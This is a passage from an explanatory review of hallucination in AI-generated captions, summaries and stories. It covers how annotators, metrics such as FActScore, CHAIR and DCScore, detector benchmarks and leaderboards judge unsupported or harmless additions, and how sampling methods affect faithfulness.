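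Three annotators judged whether each answer contained any hallucination. Their agreement was 0.41 for the random answers, 0.46 for the selected ones and 0.57 for those that people wrote with a deliberate mistake. With two possible verdicts, this measure equals 1 − 2*d*, where *d* is the share of annotator pairs who disagree. Pairs of annotators therefore disagreed on roughly 30% of the random answers and a little over 20% of the answers with a deliberate mistake. Annotators sometimes found nothing wrong in an answer with a deliberate mistake.

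The annotators also disagreed about where an error begins and ends. One model's answer included the claim that a black sheep was grazing. All three called this an invention, but one marked four short phrases, another marked two longer ones and the third marked the whole answer.

Automatic judges had more trouble. Gemma 3's label matched at least one annotator's for 66% of the human-written answers and for 46 to 57% of the model-written answers, depending on the model that wrote them. Across the ten models that Mickus and colleagues compared as judges, scores on the human-written answers correlated with scores on the model-written answers at 0.71 to 0.92. This supports using human-written mistakes to compare judges, but it does not show that the judges are reliable.

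### Metaphor and false description

SHEEP's rules suit answers to factual questions. They are less help with a caption that isn't meant literally, such as "a surfer rides time." Sahu, Ananthram and McKeown (2025), in *Mining Contextualized Visual Associations from Images for Creativity Understanding*, produced about 1.7 million such captions for the COCO photographs. They did so in four steps:

1. A vision-language model called Molmo writes a detailed description of the picture.
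2. A program picks out the concrete words in the picture's original short caption, such as "ball" or "tree," using a published list of concreteness ratings.
3. GPT-4o mini receives the detailed description, but not the picture, and suggests three associated words for each concrete word at each of five degrees of abstraction.
4. Molmo receives the picture again and writes a caption of fewer than ten words that must include one of the associated words.

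The detailed description matters because associations depend on the scene. A Christmas tree indoors suggests celebration, while a tree in a courtyard suggests something else. The degrees of abstraction come from the linguist S. I. Hayakawa's "ladder of abstraction." The table shows how "ball" changes at each degree and what share of captions people rated as acceptably grounded in the picture.

| Degree | Kind of association | "Ball" becomes | Acceptably grounded |
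|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Near synonym | Sphere | 90.1% |
| 2 | Slightly broader category | Toy | 86.8% |
| 3 | Situation or emotion | Game | 93.2% |
| 4 | Theme | Competition | 76.9% |
| 5 | Metaphor | Journey | 92.4% |

In a separate test, people ranked captions from most literal to most abstract, and the average ranks followed the intended order. The captions therefore became more abstract without becoming steadily less grounded, which is good evidence that imaginative wording need not add false details.

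The grounding figures, however, depend on a four-point scale that does not clearly distinguish metaphor from false description. A caption scored 1 if it contradicted the picture or had nothing to do with it, 2 if it had many wrong details, 3 if it had minor errors and 4 if it had no errors. Raters were told to give a 4 to any abstract caption without mistakes, so a good metaphor and an accurate literal caption should have scored the same.

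Raters do not seem to have applied this consistently. Sahu and colleagues looked at captions that had scored 3 and concluded that some had lost a point for interpretive wording, such as "poised figures" for people with umbrellas on a rainy night. They also asked another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to look for errors that significantly changed the meaning, and it found none. They then counted both 3 and 4 as acceptable. That is a reasonable reading of the ratings, but they chose the cut-off after seeing the scores and did not ask Gemini to look for small errors. A 3 could therefore mean either a minor factual mistake or a metaphor that the rater disliked.

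Agreement was also modest. Three people rated 100 of the captions, and their Fleiss' kappa was 0.303, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

A better scale could have raters judge separately whether a caption suits the picture and whether someone who took it as plain description would believe anything false. For a photograph of an old-fashioned bus parked by a road, one caption is "A journey begins in this town's serene landscape." It is harmless as a metaphor, but a reader could also take it to mean that the bus is about to leave. "A surfer rides time" carries no such risk because it makes no sense literally.

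This might also explain the dip at degree 4. Readers could take "competition" to mean that children playing with a ball are in a real match, whereas few would take "journey" literally. The study did not test this explanation, and the dip may be noise.

Software has the same difficulty. Sahu and colleagues tested OpenCLIP, which scores how well a text matches a picture and is from a family of models that some caption metrics use. They compared the creative captions with false ones that replaced an object with a similar one not in the picture, such as a car with a bus. At degree 5, OpenCLIP preferred the creative caption no more often than chance.

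### Readers who cannot check the picture

Alt text is a description that screen-reading software speaks or shows in braille in place of an image. Many people who use alt text cannot check it against the picture, but studies of blind and low-vision readers suggest that they still want more than a bare list of visible things.

Blind and low-vision readers want different descriptions depending on where a picture appears. Kreiss, Bennett and colleagues (2022), in *Context Matters for Image Descriptions for Accessibility*, use the example of a picture of a park with a gazebo and a sculpture. A careful description of the gazebo suits an encyclopedia article about gazebos but is little use in one about sculpture. They asked 16 blind and low-vision people to rate 68 descriptions placed in Wikipedia articles. A description's relevance to the article predicted its overall rating about as strongly as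 how well it helped people imagine the picture. These readers also tended to prefer longer descriptions, although guidelines often recommend short ones. Sighted raters had no such preference.

Stangl, Verma and colleagues (2021) interviewed 28 blind and low-vision people for *Going Beyond One-Size-Fits-All Image Descriptions* about how their needs change with their goal and where they find an image. An earlier study, summarized in Microsoft's *Alt text that informs*, covered seven kinds of source, from news to online dating. According to Kreiss and colleagues, readers want some details in any setting, such as who is in the picture, their facial expressions and the type of place, but want others, such as hair color, only in some. *Computer Vision and Conflicting Values* (2021) adds that on social networks, readers want to know people's gender and race.

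Several of these are inferences that the Flickr30K workers often based on stereotypes. A detail can be relevant because readers want to know it, even if the picture doesn't show it. Sometimes the surrounding page supplies the detail, as when a news article names the person photographed. The source is then both the picture and the article. Otherwise, a describer can report what is visible. For example, "a gray-haired woman holding a baby" lets the reader consider "grandmother" without presenting it as fact.

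Interpretation can be useful in an image description. In *Querying Multimodal Scientific Papers with AI* (2026), a blind or low-vision neuroscience researcher wanted to hear what a figure meant before what it looked like, because the meaning helped him build a mental image that he could then correct. Another participant was confused when a description left out some of a figure's panels.

The harm from mistakes is clearest in daily use. Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, followed 20 experienced blind and low-vision users for two weeks. Their app used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to describe photographs and answer questions about them. The descriptions averaged 2.9 out of 3 for accuracy, but 22.2% of the answers to follow-up questions were wrong. Some errors were hard to notice, such as a medicine dose given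 as 100 mg instead of 200 mg. Participants still rated the app's trustworthiness at 3.76 out of 5.

The gap between descriptions and answers may partly reflect the level of detail each requires. A model describing a kitchen counter can leave out a label it cannot read clearly, but it needs that label to answer a question about the dose. The model could decline to answer, and in this study it did so 10.8% of the time.

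One participant in *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026) said hallucinations destroy trust in the whole description because a user can't easily tell which part is real. But participants often blamed low-stakes errors on their own camera angle or lighting.

Showing users where several descriptions of an image differ can help them find unreliable claims. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (Chen, Iyer and Pavel, 2025) presents a tool that collects nine descriptions from three models and reports where they agree and disagree. It might describe a chair as "red, pink, or magenta," which is more informative than "possibly red." With the tool, the 15 blind and low-vision participants identified unreliable claims 4.9 times as often as they did with a single description. The method cannot expose an error that every model makes.

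### What a story may change

Someone writing a story about a picture may invent details, but usually only within limits. Oliveira and Martins de Matos (2025), in *StoryReasoning Dataset*, allow a storyteller to guess at a character's thoughts or past, but not to describe a character who is clearly crying in the picture as happy. *Envisioning Narrative Intelligence* (2023) found similar restraint in stories that people wrote about images. The writers changed the mood of a scene to advance the plot but kept the people and objects within reason.

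In *Visual Writing Prompts*, Hong, Sayeed and colleagues (2023) measured how much people invent. They collected stories about sequences of film stills, then labeled the events in 25 of them and in 25 stories from an older collection based on personal photo albums.

| Events in the stories | Film stills | Photo albums |
|---|---|---|
| Shown in the matching picture | 54.9% | 45.2% |
| Not shown, but possible to infer | 44.8% | 46.4% |
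| Neither | 0.3% | 8.3% |

Nearly half the events were therefore absent from the matching picture, and most of those could be inferred from the other pictures or from earlier in the story. The film-still stories had very few unsupported events, partly because writers received names and close-ups of the main characters and reviewers could reject a story that did not fit the pictures.

"Possible to infer" also has to be a looser standard here than in SHEEP. In one of the film-still stories, a man named Jack is on the phone about a business deal that is going badly. A picture can show a man looking tense on the phone, but mentioning the failing deal in a factual caption would be an error unless something in the picture suggested it.

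Oliveira and Martins de Matos measured four kinds of error in model-written stories: characters or objects that appear in no frame, wrong visual details such as color, wrong relationships or actions, and invented details of the setting. Training a model on their stories reduced the average number of errors per story from 4.06 to 3.56, although relationship errors rose slightly, from 0.60 to 0.63. Other models counted the errors, and their agreement on hallucinations was low, with an alpha of 0.34.

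The last category is hard to apply because it includes any "contextual details not supported by visual evidence." An invented childhood memory fits that description, but the task allows speculation about a character's past. A strict judge could count this permitted invention as an error, and the error totals would then partly measure how imaginative the story was.

Whether an added detail counts as a hallucination also depends on what the storyteller is supposed to work from. *StoryMovie* (2026) pairs 1,757 stories about film sequences with the films' scripts and subtitles, because a model can identify the right characters and still get their relationships or feelings wrong. Inventing that two characters are sisters is acceptable if the user supplies only stills and nothing in them rules it out, but it is a mistake if the user wants the film's own story.

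Staying close to the pictures doesn't make a story good, either. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) reviews comparisons of stories that people and models wrote for the same film images, and suggests that the human stories were less tied to visual detail.

### Three texts for the woman at the bus stop

Suppose the photograph shows the woman in a blue coat, looking down an empty road. If it illustrates a news article about cuts to rural buses, the alt text might be "A woman with a suitcase waits alone at a bus stop beside an empty road." "Waits" is an inference, but the stop and her gaze support it well. On a luggage shop's website, the alt text for the same photograph would need to describe the suitcase. "She is leaving home for good" would be confabulation on either page, and a blind reader would have little chance of noticing the error.

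A catalogue entry for a photo archive has to help people find the picture and may also serve as evidence about it. Van Miltenburg points to a tradition in library science that divides image description into levels, from concrete physical features to abstract context. A cataloguer following this approach could list the woman, the suitcase and the bus stop as visible content, take the place and date from the photographer's records, and enter "departure" separately as a theme. A historian could then search for pictures of departure without mistaking the theme for a record of what the woman was doing.

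A writer who uses the photograph as a story prompt can decide that the woman in it has quarreled with her sister and told nobody where she is going, and that the town is Springfield or Dayton. But if the story will appear with the photograph, her coat should stay blue and her suitcase should not become a guitar case. She can have a dog at home, but not one beside her at the stop, because anyone looking at the picture would see that it isn't there.

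## How is faithfulness measured, and how do the measures treat harmless additions?

Comparing models means checking thousands of summaries or captions, so researchers usually use software for most of the work. Nearly all of this software tests only whether the source supports what the text says, not whether a reader would welcome an addition or whether the request allowed it. A measure can therefore work as intended and still count Mr Juncker's title as an error.

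### Checking a summary piece by piece

Suppose a model turns the sentence about the council vote into this summary: "The council voted to close the Elm Street library. Public libraries lend books. The closure is a heartbreaking loss for the neighborhood. The library is in Springfield." The source supports only the first sentence. The second is true background, the third is mostly evaluative color, and the fourth is a guess. The results below for this summary illustrate how each kind of method works and are not the output of real systems. Many details about the methods come from *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026), which compared seven hallucination detectors.

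An entailment classifier takes two texts and estimates whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. AlignScore, a detector based on a similar idea, splits the summary into sentences *s*₁ to *s*ₙ and the source into chunks *d*₁ to *d*ₘ. It estimates how well each chunk supports each sentence, keeps the best result for each sentence and averages them:

score = (1/*n*) Σⱼ maxᵢ *a*(*d*ᵢ, *s*ⱼ)

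Here *a* is close to 1 if the chunk contains everything in the sentence and does not contradict it. In the library summary, the first sentence would score near 1 and the other three near 0, for a total of about 0.25. The fact about lending books would score about as low as the guessed city. A real classifier might give the background fact a higher score, because the people who labeled its training examples may also have relied on common knowledge.

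QAGS, a question-answering check from 2020, generates questions from the summary, answers each one from both the summary and the source, and compares the answers. "What do public libraries lend?" gets the answer "books" from the summary and no answer from the source, so the method records a mismatch. The same happens with "Which city is the library in?" But the evaluative sentence might pass. A program could turn it into "What is a heartbreaking loss for the neighborhood?", and a reader of either text might answer "the closing of the library." Because the evaluation is part of the question, comparing the answers doesn't test it.

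A sentence can also contain both supported and unsupported content, which is why some methods split text into separate claims. FActScore, from 2023, breaks a text into short "atomic facts" and calculates the share that a reference supports:

FActScore = supported facts / all facts

The program could split the library summary into six claims: the council held a vote, the vote was to close the Elm Street library, public libraries lend books, the closure is a loss for the neighborhood, the loss is heartbreaking, and the library is in Springfield. The source supports two of them, so the score is 2/6, or 0.33. If the program kept "heartbreaking loss" as one claim, the score for the same text would be 2/5, or 0.40.

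The choice of reference has a larger effect on how harmless additions are scored. FActScore was designed for biographies that models wrote from memory, with Wikipedia as the reference. If the reference were the source plus an encyclopedia, the claim that public libraries lend books would also count as supported, and the summary would score 3/6. The same formula can measure faithfulness or factuality depending on the reference, so readers need to know the reference to interpret a score.

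MiniCheck also judges one claim or sentence at a time, and its training makes it a strict test of faithfulness. For part of the training data, its developers generated claims by summarizing real documents, then removed sentences from the documents so that some claims were no longer supported. Those claims were as true as before but now served as examples of unsupported claims. This should train the model to judge a claim only against the document, regardless of whether the claim is true.

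### Judges and span detectors

A general-purpose language model can also act as the judge if it is given the source, the summary and instructions. The standard is easy to change because it is set in the instructions. If they require the judge to flag anything the source does not state or imply, it should flag all three additions in the library summary. If they allow common knowledge, the sentence about lending books passes. If they exempt opinions, "heartbreaking" passes, and the judge may also accept the implied claim that people in the neighborhood valued the library. Two judges with different instructions can therefore produce different error rates for the same summaries, even if both follow their instructions correctly.

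Span detectors mark the exact words that lack support. RAGTruth is both a dataset and a detector trained on it. For the dataset, people read answers, descriptions of data and summaries that models had produced from supplied evidence, and highlighted the words that the evidence contradicted or did not support. The detector is a version of Llama 2 trained on about 18,000 of these examples to output the unsupported spans. In the library summary, it would probably mark "Public libraries lend books," "heartbreaking loss for the neighborhood" and "Springfield." An editor could not tell from the marks which of the three are serious.

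| Method | "Public libraries lend books" | "Heartbreaking loss" | "Springfield" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment classifier | Probably flagged | Flagged | Flagged |
| Question answering | Flagged | May pass | Flagged |
| Claims checked against the source | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged |
| Claims checked against the source and an encyclopedia | Passes | Flagged | Flagged |
| Model as judge | Depends on instructions | Depends on instructions | Flagged |
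| Span detector | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged |

Researchers usually score span detectors by comparing their marks with those of human annotators. Precision is the share of the detector's marked words that the annotators also marked, and recall is the share of the annotators' marked words that the detector found. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Scoring detectors by word overlap can make a useful one look poor. Suppose an annotator marks only the word "Springfield," and the detector marks all five words of "The library is in Springfield." Recall is 1, but precision is 1/5, so F1 is 0.33 even though the detector found the error.

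### Captions and the advantage of saying little

The oldest widely used measure of hallucination in captions, CHAIR (2018), considers only objects. It looks for words that refer to any of 80 kinds of object and compares them with a list of what the picture contains. It has two versions, one for individual objects and one for whole captions:

CHAIRᵢ = mentioned objects that are not in the picture / all mentioned objects

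CHAIRₛ = captions with at least one such object / all captions

Suppose the photograph of the woman at the bus stop also shows a bench, and a model writes, "A woman with a suitcase sits on a bench with her dog, waiting for a bus." The caption mentions five objects: a person, a suitcase, a bench, a dog and a bus. The photograph shows no dog or bus, so CHAIRᵢ is 2/5. If this is one of four captions and the other three have no such errors, CHAIRₛ is 1/4.

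The dog is invented, but the bus stop makes it reasonable to infer that the woman is waiting for a bus. That inference doesn't imply that a bus is present. CHAIR counts the bus as an error anyway because it matches words without considering their context. Adding the unsupported sentence "She is leaving home for good" would leave the score unchanged, because it names none of the 80 kinds of object.

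It also gives a perfect score to the caption "A woman." Each extra detail is another chance to be wrong, while leaving something out costs nothing. AMBER, a benchmark from 2023, addresses this by reporting coverage alongside the hallucination score:

coverage = objects in the picture that the caption mentions / all annotated objects in the picture

If annotators listed a woman, a suitcase, a bench, a coat, a road and a sign, three possible captions would compare as follows.

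| Caption | Share of mentioned objects not in the picture | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| "A woman." | 0% | 17% |
| "A woman with a suitcase sits on a bench with her dog, waiting for a bus." | 40% | 50% |
| "A woman in a coat sits on a bench with her suitcase." | 0% | 67% |

The first and third captions tie if only errors count, though the third is far more useful.

Length matters even more when one error makes the whole output count as wrong. If every sentence had an independent 2% chance of containing an unsupported claim, about 6% of three-sentence summaries would contain one, compared with 18% of ten-sentence summaries. The model that wrote the longer summaries would look three times as unreliable, even though its error rate per sentence was the same. Copying from the source also avoids errors, so some researchers correct scores for that too.

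A count of objects is too crude for long captions that describe colors, positions and actions. Ye, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Painting with Words*, developed a measure called DCScore that combines accuracy and coverage for all the content in a caption. It has three steps:

1. People split a detailed reference caption into the smallest pieces of information that make sense alone. A language model does the same for the generated caption, and labels each piece as descriptive or non-descriptive.
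2. A language model checks which pieces of the generated caption the reference also states or implies.
3. GPT-4o answers yes or no to whether each piece is correct for the picture.

Precision is the share of pieces that are correct. Recall needs a little more care, because a generated caption may correctly mention something that the reference leaves out. If *M* is the number of pieces in the reference, *Q* the number that match it and *E* the number of correct extra pieces, then:

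recall = (*Q* + *E*) / (*M* + *E*)

Suppose the reference has ten pieces and a generated caption has eight. Four match the reference, two are correct but new, and two are wrong. Precision is 6/8 and recall is 6/12, so F1 is 0.60. A caption consisting of one correct piece, "A woman," would have perfect precision but a recall of only 1/10, for an F1 of 0.18.

Without the two correct extra pieces, recall in this example would have been only 4/10. DCScore therefore credits a true detail that the reference writer left out, whereas a measure that relies only on the reference could give that detail no credit or even count it as a mistake.

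It also gives some weight to content that does not directly describe the picture. Ye and colleagues calculate one F1 for all the pieces and another for the descriptive pieces alone, then average the two. A wrong descriptive detail, such as a nonexistent dog, lowers both F1 scores. A remark such as "The scene feels lonely" affects only the first, provided the language model has labeled it non-descriptive. The remark can even raise the average if GPT-4o marks it correct, but a yes-or-no check is poorly suited to interpretation.

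To test DCScore, Ye and colleagues asked experienced annotators to rate 500 captions. DCScore's correlation with their ratings was 0.66, and the next best of the 13 other measures reached 0.42. FaithScore, which also checks separate facts but has no similar measure of coverage, reached 0.19. That suggests people value coverage when they judge a caption, although the two measures differ in other ways too. DCScore's correlation fell to 0.55 when Ye and colleagues replaced the detailed references with short ones like those in COCO.

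### How often detectors find the errors

All these methods depend on detecting unsupported content correctly, which is difficult. On FaithBench, detectors available in 2024 had a balanced accuracy of around 50%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of hallucinated summaries a detector flags and the share of consistent ones it passes, so guessing also gives 50%. FaithBench contains only hard cases, so the detectors should do better on ordinary summaries.

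Huang and Lane's SHAM-Bench combines 6,461 examples from six existing datasets and covers six tasks, including summarization, translation and data-to-text generation. Among the detectors in the main comparison that mark spans, the RAGTruth detector had the best average F1 across tasks, at 0.518. GPT-5-mini, a general-purpose model that received only instructions, scored 0.498.

The datasets differ widely, which the averages don't show. The table shows the F1 for spans in three sets of summaries, the last adapted from the BBC study by Maynez and colleagues.

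| Detector | RAGTruth summaries | FaithBench | BBC summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | 0.835 | 0.323 | 0.357 |
| LettuceDetect | 0.695 | 0.307 | 0.559 |
| PsiloQA | 0.053 | 0.225 | 0.547 |
| GPT-5-mini with instructions | 0.541 | 0.387 | 0.514 |
| *Share of words that annotators marked* | *3.0%* | *15.4%* | *46.6%* |

The RAGTruth and LettuceDetect detectors were both trained on the RAGTruth dataset, and they do much better on summaries from that dataset. Huang and Lane found that such detectors tend to mark about as much hallucination as their training data contains. RAGTruth's training summaries have few marked words, so the RAGTruth detector marks too little in other texts. In PsiloQA's training data, 96% of examples contain a hallucination, and the PsiloQA detector marks too much when errors are rare. GPT-5-mini had no such training and was the most consistent across tasks.

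The high scores on RAGTruth summaries also call for some caution because the averages appear to include outputs in which annotators marked nothing. A detector gets full credit on these outputs if it marks nothing either. In a dataset with few errors, it can therefore earn much of its score by marking nothing in good summaries, which is useful but doesn't show that it can find errors.

Letting a model reason before answering helped with both. For Qwen3-4B, a small open model, reasoning raised average F1 from 0.298 to 0.442, partly because the model marked less supported text. GPT-5-mini improved from 0.425 to 0.498.

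Some of the remaining failures may be errors by the annotators rather than the detector. GPT-5-mini's marks overlapped with 7,542 of the 10,066 spans annotators marked, or about 75%. Huang and Lane asked a newer model, GPT-5.4, to explain the 2,524 misses.

| GPT-5.4's explanation | Share of missed spans |
|---|---|
| Labeling error | 64% |
| Overgeneralization | 14% |
| Unsupported detail | 11% |
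| Misattribution | 7% |
| Subjective language | 3% |

No one checked these classifications by hand, so the percentages are approximate. The "labeling error" category is broad and includes acceptable paraphrases and modest inferences. No category covers true additions that a reader would welcome. GPT-5.4 could have classified such an addition as a modest inference, which would count as the annotator's mistake, or as an unsupported detail, which would count as the detector's.

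"Subjective language" covers evaluative, promotional or sentimental wording that the source does not support, such as "friendly," "cozy," "popular" or "beautiful." The "heartbreaking loss" in the library summary would belong here. Huang and Lane call such wording softer than an invented fact but still count it as hallucination. Some claims in this category are easier to test than others, since visitor numbers could show that a restaurant isn't popular, but nothing comparable could refute "beautiful."

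The 3% is about 76 spans. GPT-5.4 classified only the spans that GPT-5-mini had missed, so this figure doesn't show that evaluative language is rare or that detectors usually catch it. Measuring how often detectors flag such language would require classifying the spans they found as well.

SHAM-Bench also reduces FaithBench's questionable, benign and unwanted labels to two, hallucinated and not hallucinated. The change makes FaithBench compatible with the other datasets, but it removes the information needed to study harmless additions. If benign spans count as hallucinated, a detector gets as much credit for marking the word "film" in a summary about *Finding Dory* as for marking an invented dose. If they don't, marking "film" is a false alarm. Either way, a detector gets no credit for recognizing that the addition is unsupported but harmless.

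Finding errors in long image captions seems even harder. *DetailVerifyBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) tested this with 1,000 pictures, including photographs, film frames, posters, charts and screenshots. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the captions, which averaged more than 200 words. Annotators corrected the mistakes while keeping as much of the original wording as possible, and the words they changed were marked as errors. About 26% of the captions for nature photographs contained at least one error, compared with 90% of those for posters.

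The open model Qwen3.5-397B was best at locating these errors, with an F1 of 0.13. GPT-5.4 scored 0.07. Mistakes in reading text were easier to find than mistakes about the relative positions of objects. Models also had trouble noticing when a caption wrongly mentioned an object that usually belongs in the scene. For example, most models missed a caption's false mention of the Safari icon in a Mac's Dock, where it normally appears. Models may have trouble spotting plausible guesses for much the same reason that models make them.

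Wang and colleagues also created a second version with artificial errors. They asked one model to introduce mistakes into the corrected caption. A second model tried to find them from the text alone, and the researchers removed any it caught. After two rounds, the remaining errors should have been impossible to spot without the picture.

Even so, the artificial errors were much easier to find than real ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.66 on the artificial errors and 0.12 on the real ones. Models ranked in a similar order on both versions, with a correlation of 0.856, so artificial errors can help in choosing a detector. But scores on them greatly overstate how many real mistakes it will find.

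DetailVerifyBench helps little with evaluative additions because its prompts asked Gemini for verifiable visual facts, not for emotional atmosphere or guesses about what would happen next. A detector that flagged every mention of loneliness would have few chances to do so here. It also doesn't show that GPT-4o's checks in DCScore are unreliable, because judging one short claim is easier than finding a few wrong words among 200.

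### What two leaderboards count as an error

Vectara, which sells tools for detecting and correcting hallucinations, runs a leaderboard of how often models hallucinate when they summarize. Its newer version, launched in late 2025, uses more than 7,700 articles on subjects such as law, medicine, sports and finance. Vectara's own detector, HHEM, scores each summary from 0 to 1, and anything below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries below that threshold, so a summary with one serious error counts the same as one with five.

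The instructions require models to use only the passage, make no inferences and keep the passage's tone. In the library example, "Public libraries lend books" would break the first rule, and "heartbreaking" would probably break the third. "A majority voted for closure" would arguably break the second, although it follows from the 7–4 vote. HHEM could still reasonably accept that sentence, because it checks whether a summary is consistent with the passage, not whether the model followed every instruction.

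Vectara leaves refusals out of the hallucination rate, so a model could improve its rate by declining to summarize difficult articles. To make this visible, Vectara also publishes each model's answer rate and average summary length, but none of these figures measures coverage. Vectara's ranking of the top 25 includes only models that answered at least 95% of the time.

At launch, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest hallucination rate, 3.3%. Several models known for stronger reasoning did worse, with Gemini 3 Pro at 13.6% and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both above 10%. These models may have invented more, but they may also have written longer summaries or added more background. The rate alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

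FACTS Grounding, a benchmark from Google DeepMind (2024), does more to discourage unhelpful answers. Models receive a document of up to 32,000 tokens (about 20,000 words) and must summarize it, answer a question about it or rewrite part of it. Judge models first assess whether the response properly addresses the request, then whether it is fully grounded in the document. A vague or evasive answer should fail the first check even if it is entirely correct. The original version averaged the scores of three judges from different companies, which reduces the influence of any one judge's bias.

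| | Vectara leaderboard | FACTS Grounding |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | One summary | One response |
| Counts as a failure | HHEM score below 0.5 | Inadequate answer, or any content not grounded in the document |
| Refusals | Left out of the hallucination rate | Fail the first check |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 13.6% of summaries hallucinated | 69.0% of responses succeeded |

Gemini 3 Pro failed about 14% of the time on one test and 31% on the other. The tests use different tasks, judges and definitions of failure, so both figures could be right. Both results are from late 2025 and do not cover the newest models.

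FACTS Grounding has no category for harmless additions. If the judges were strict, a correct explanation of an abbreviation could make an otherwise faithful response fail because the document didn't support it. According to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind launches new AI fact-checking benchmark with Gemini in the lead*, people screened out tasks that called for creativity or expert knowledge. This makes strict judging fairer, because few of the remaining requests would permit invention, but it also means the benchmark can't test whether a model invents only when invention is welcome.

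Closed-book benchmarks measure factuality rather than faithfulness, though people often discuss both as hallucination. They ask a model factual questions without giving it a source, so an error is a false answer, not an unsupported one. "Public libraries lend books" would be correct in a closed-book test. In two of SHAM-Bench's six tasks, models answered questions or wrote biographies from memory, and Huang and Lane used GPT-5 to find evidence afterward. The benchmark's overall scores for detectors therefore mix tests of faithfulness with tests of factuality.

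The choice of test affects which model looks better. On the closed-book test in the wider FACTS suite, Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 63.2%. On FACTS Grounding, which measures whether a model stays with the document it is given, the older model did better, with 74.2% to the newer one's 69.0%.

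## Does more varied output have to be less faithful?

Someone who asks a model for ten summaries of an article usually wants them to differ. Models normally vary their output by making some choices at random, and a random choice can change a fact as easily as a phrase. Early experiments on summarization found that more varied output was less faithful. Later work suggests that the loss of faithfulness depends on where in the text the variety occurs and how certain the model is about what the source says.

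### How a model picks the next word

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, *z*, and converts the scores into probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Beam search develops several versions of the text at once and returns the one with the highest overall probability. Sampling draws each token at random according to the probabilities.

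Temperature, *T*, controls how evenly the model spreads those probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

*XTC* (2026), a paper on a newer sampling method, describes temperature as the oldest way to control diversity. A temperature of 1 leaves the token probabilities unchanged. Lower values favor the most likely tokens, and higher values give unlikely ones a better chance. Top-*k* sampling draws only from the *k* most probable tokens. Nucleus sampling draws from the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to a set total, such as 0.9, so the group grows when probability is spread over more tokens.

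Suppose a model summarizing the council's 7–4 vote has to choose an adjective for "a ___ majority" and a number for "7 votes to ___." For simplicity, suppose it assigns the same set of probabilities to its options in both places.

| Adjective | Number | *T* = 0.5 | *T* = 1 | *T* = 2 | Nucleus, 0.9 (*T* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| clear | 4 | 97.2% | 80% | 55% | 87% |
| solid | 5 | 2.2% | 12% | 21% | 13% |
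| comfortable | 3 | 0.5% | 6% | 15% | 0% |
| decisive | 6 | 0.1% | 2% | 9% | 0% |

At a temperature of 2, the model replaces "clear" with another adjective 45% of the time, which does little harm. It also gets the count wrong 45% of the time. Nucleus sampling rules out 3 and 6 but leaves a 13% chance of 5. Both methods use only the probabilities, which don't show whether the source leaves the writer a choice.

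A good model would give the correct number a much higher probability than any one adjective. If it gave "4" a probability of 99.5%, sampling at a temperature of 1 would produce a wrong count about once in 200 summaries, while the adjective could still vary freely. Output can therefore vary with little loss of faithfulness if the model gives nearly all the probability to the correct answer wherever the source permits only one. But high temperatures make errors more common even then. With three equally likely wrong counts, a temperature of 2 would raise the error rate to about one in ten.

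Real models don't separate good next tokens from bad ones very cleanly. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, studied the ranked lists of possible next tokens in 14 models. They had the model complete the text after each candidate token, then used a judge model to check whether the result was grammatical and made sense. Good and bad candidates were mixed together far down the list, so any cutoff either excluded good ones or included bad ones.

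These losses multiply over a long text. If a cutoff kept 90% of the good continuations at each of 20 steps, only about 12% of the good texts would remain possible. Banayeeanzade and colleagues didn't test whether a source supported the text. Support is probably harder to judge from rank, because "7 votes to 5" is as grammatical and sensible as "7 votes to 4," even when the source supports only one of them.

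### The summarization experiments of 2021 and 2023

In *Focus Attention*, Aralikatte, Narayan and colleagues (2021) tried to keep random word choices close to the topic of the source. Their model learns which words are related to each part of an article. As it writes, it raises the scores of words related to the part it is drawing on.

Focus sampling produces variety by making its random choice before the writing starts. It draws 10,000 tokens that suit the article's topic from a vocabulary of about 50,000, adds common words such as "the," and blocks everything else. Beam search then looks for the highest-scoring summary that uses only the allowed tokens.

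The researchers generated ten summaries for each BBC article in the XSum test set. The table gives results for one of their two models. The entailment score comes from a classifier that estimates whether a summary follows from its article.

| Method | Different summaries out of 10 | Distinct three-token sequences | Entailment score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-*k* sampling | 9.99 | 58.1% | 20.3 |
| Nucleus sampling | 9.99 | 63.2% | 18.0 |
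| Focus sampling | 1.61 | 43.9% | 34.3 |
| Focus and nucleus sampling together | 9.98 | 48.2% | 25.9 |
| Beam search, one summary | – | – | 41.3 |

Ordinary sampling cut the entailment score by half or more compared with beam search. One article reported that Australia had expelled an Israeli diplomat over forged passports used in a killing in Dubai. A version of the model without focus attention, using nucleus sampling, wrote in its summary that the passports were used "436 kilometres (300 miles) from Canberra."

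Focus sampling lost much less, but it also produced far less variety, with fewer than two different summaries per ten attempts on average. Its score of 34.3 therefore can't be compared fairly with the 18.0 for nucleus sampling. Combining the two methods allows a fairer comparison, because nearly every summary was then different. The combination scored 25.9, which suggests that restricting the vocabulary did help this model. For the other model, the same combination raised the score only from 23.2 to 24.8, and adding focus sampling to top-*k* sampling lowered it from 28.5 to 22.8.

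A restricted vocabulary also can't guarantee a faithful summary, because a model can make a false statement using only relevant words. For example, a summary of an article about a council could wrongly give a result as "7 votes to 5", since both numbers could easily appear in the article.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Fidelity-Enriched Contrastive Search*, used no randomness at all. They started from contrastive search, a method that picks from the few most probable tokens and penalizes any that resemble what the model has already written. They added a reward for resembling the source. For each candidate token *v*:

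score(*v*) = (1 − α − β) × probability of *v* − α × similarity to the text so far + β × similarity to the source

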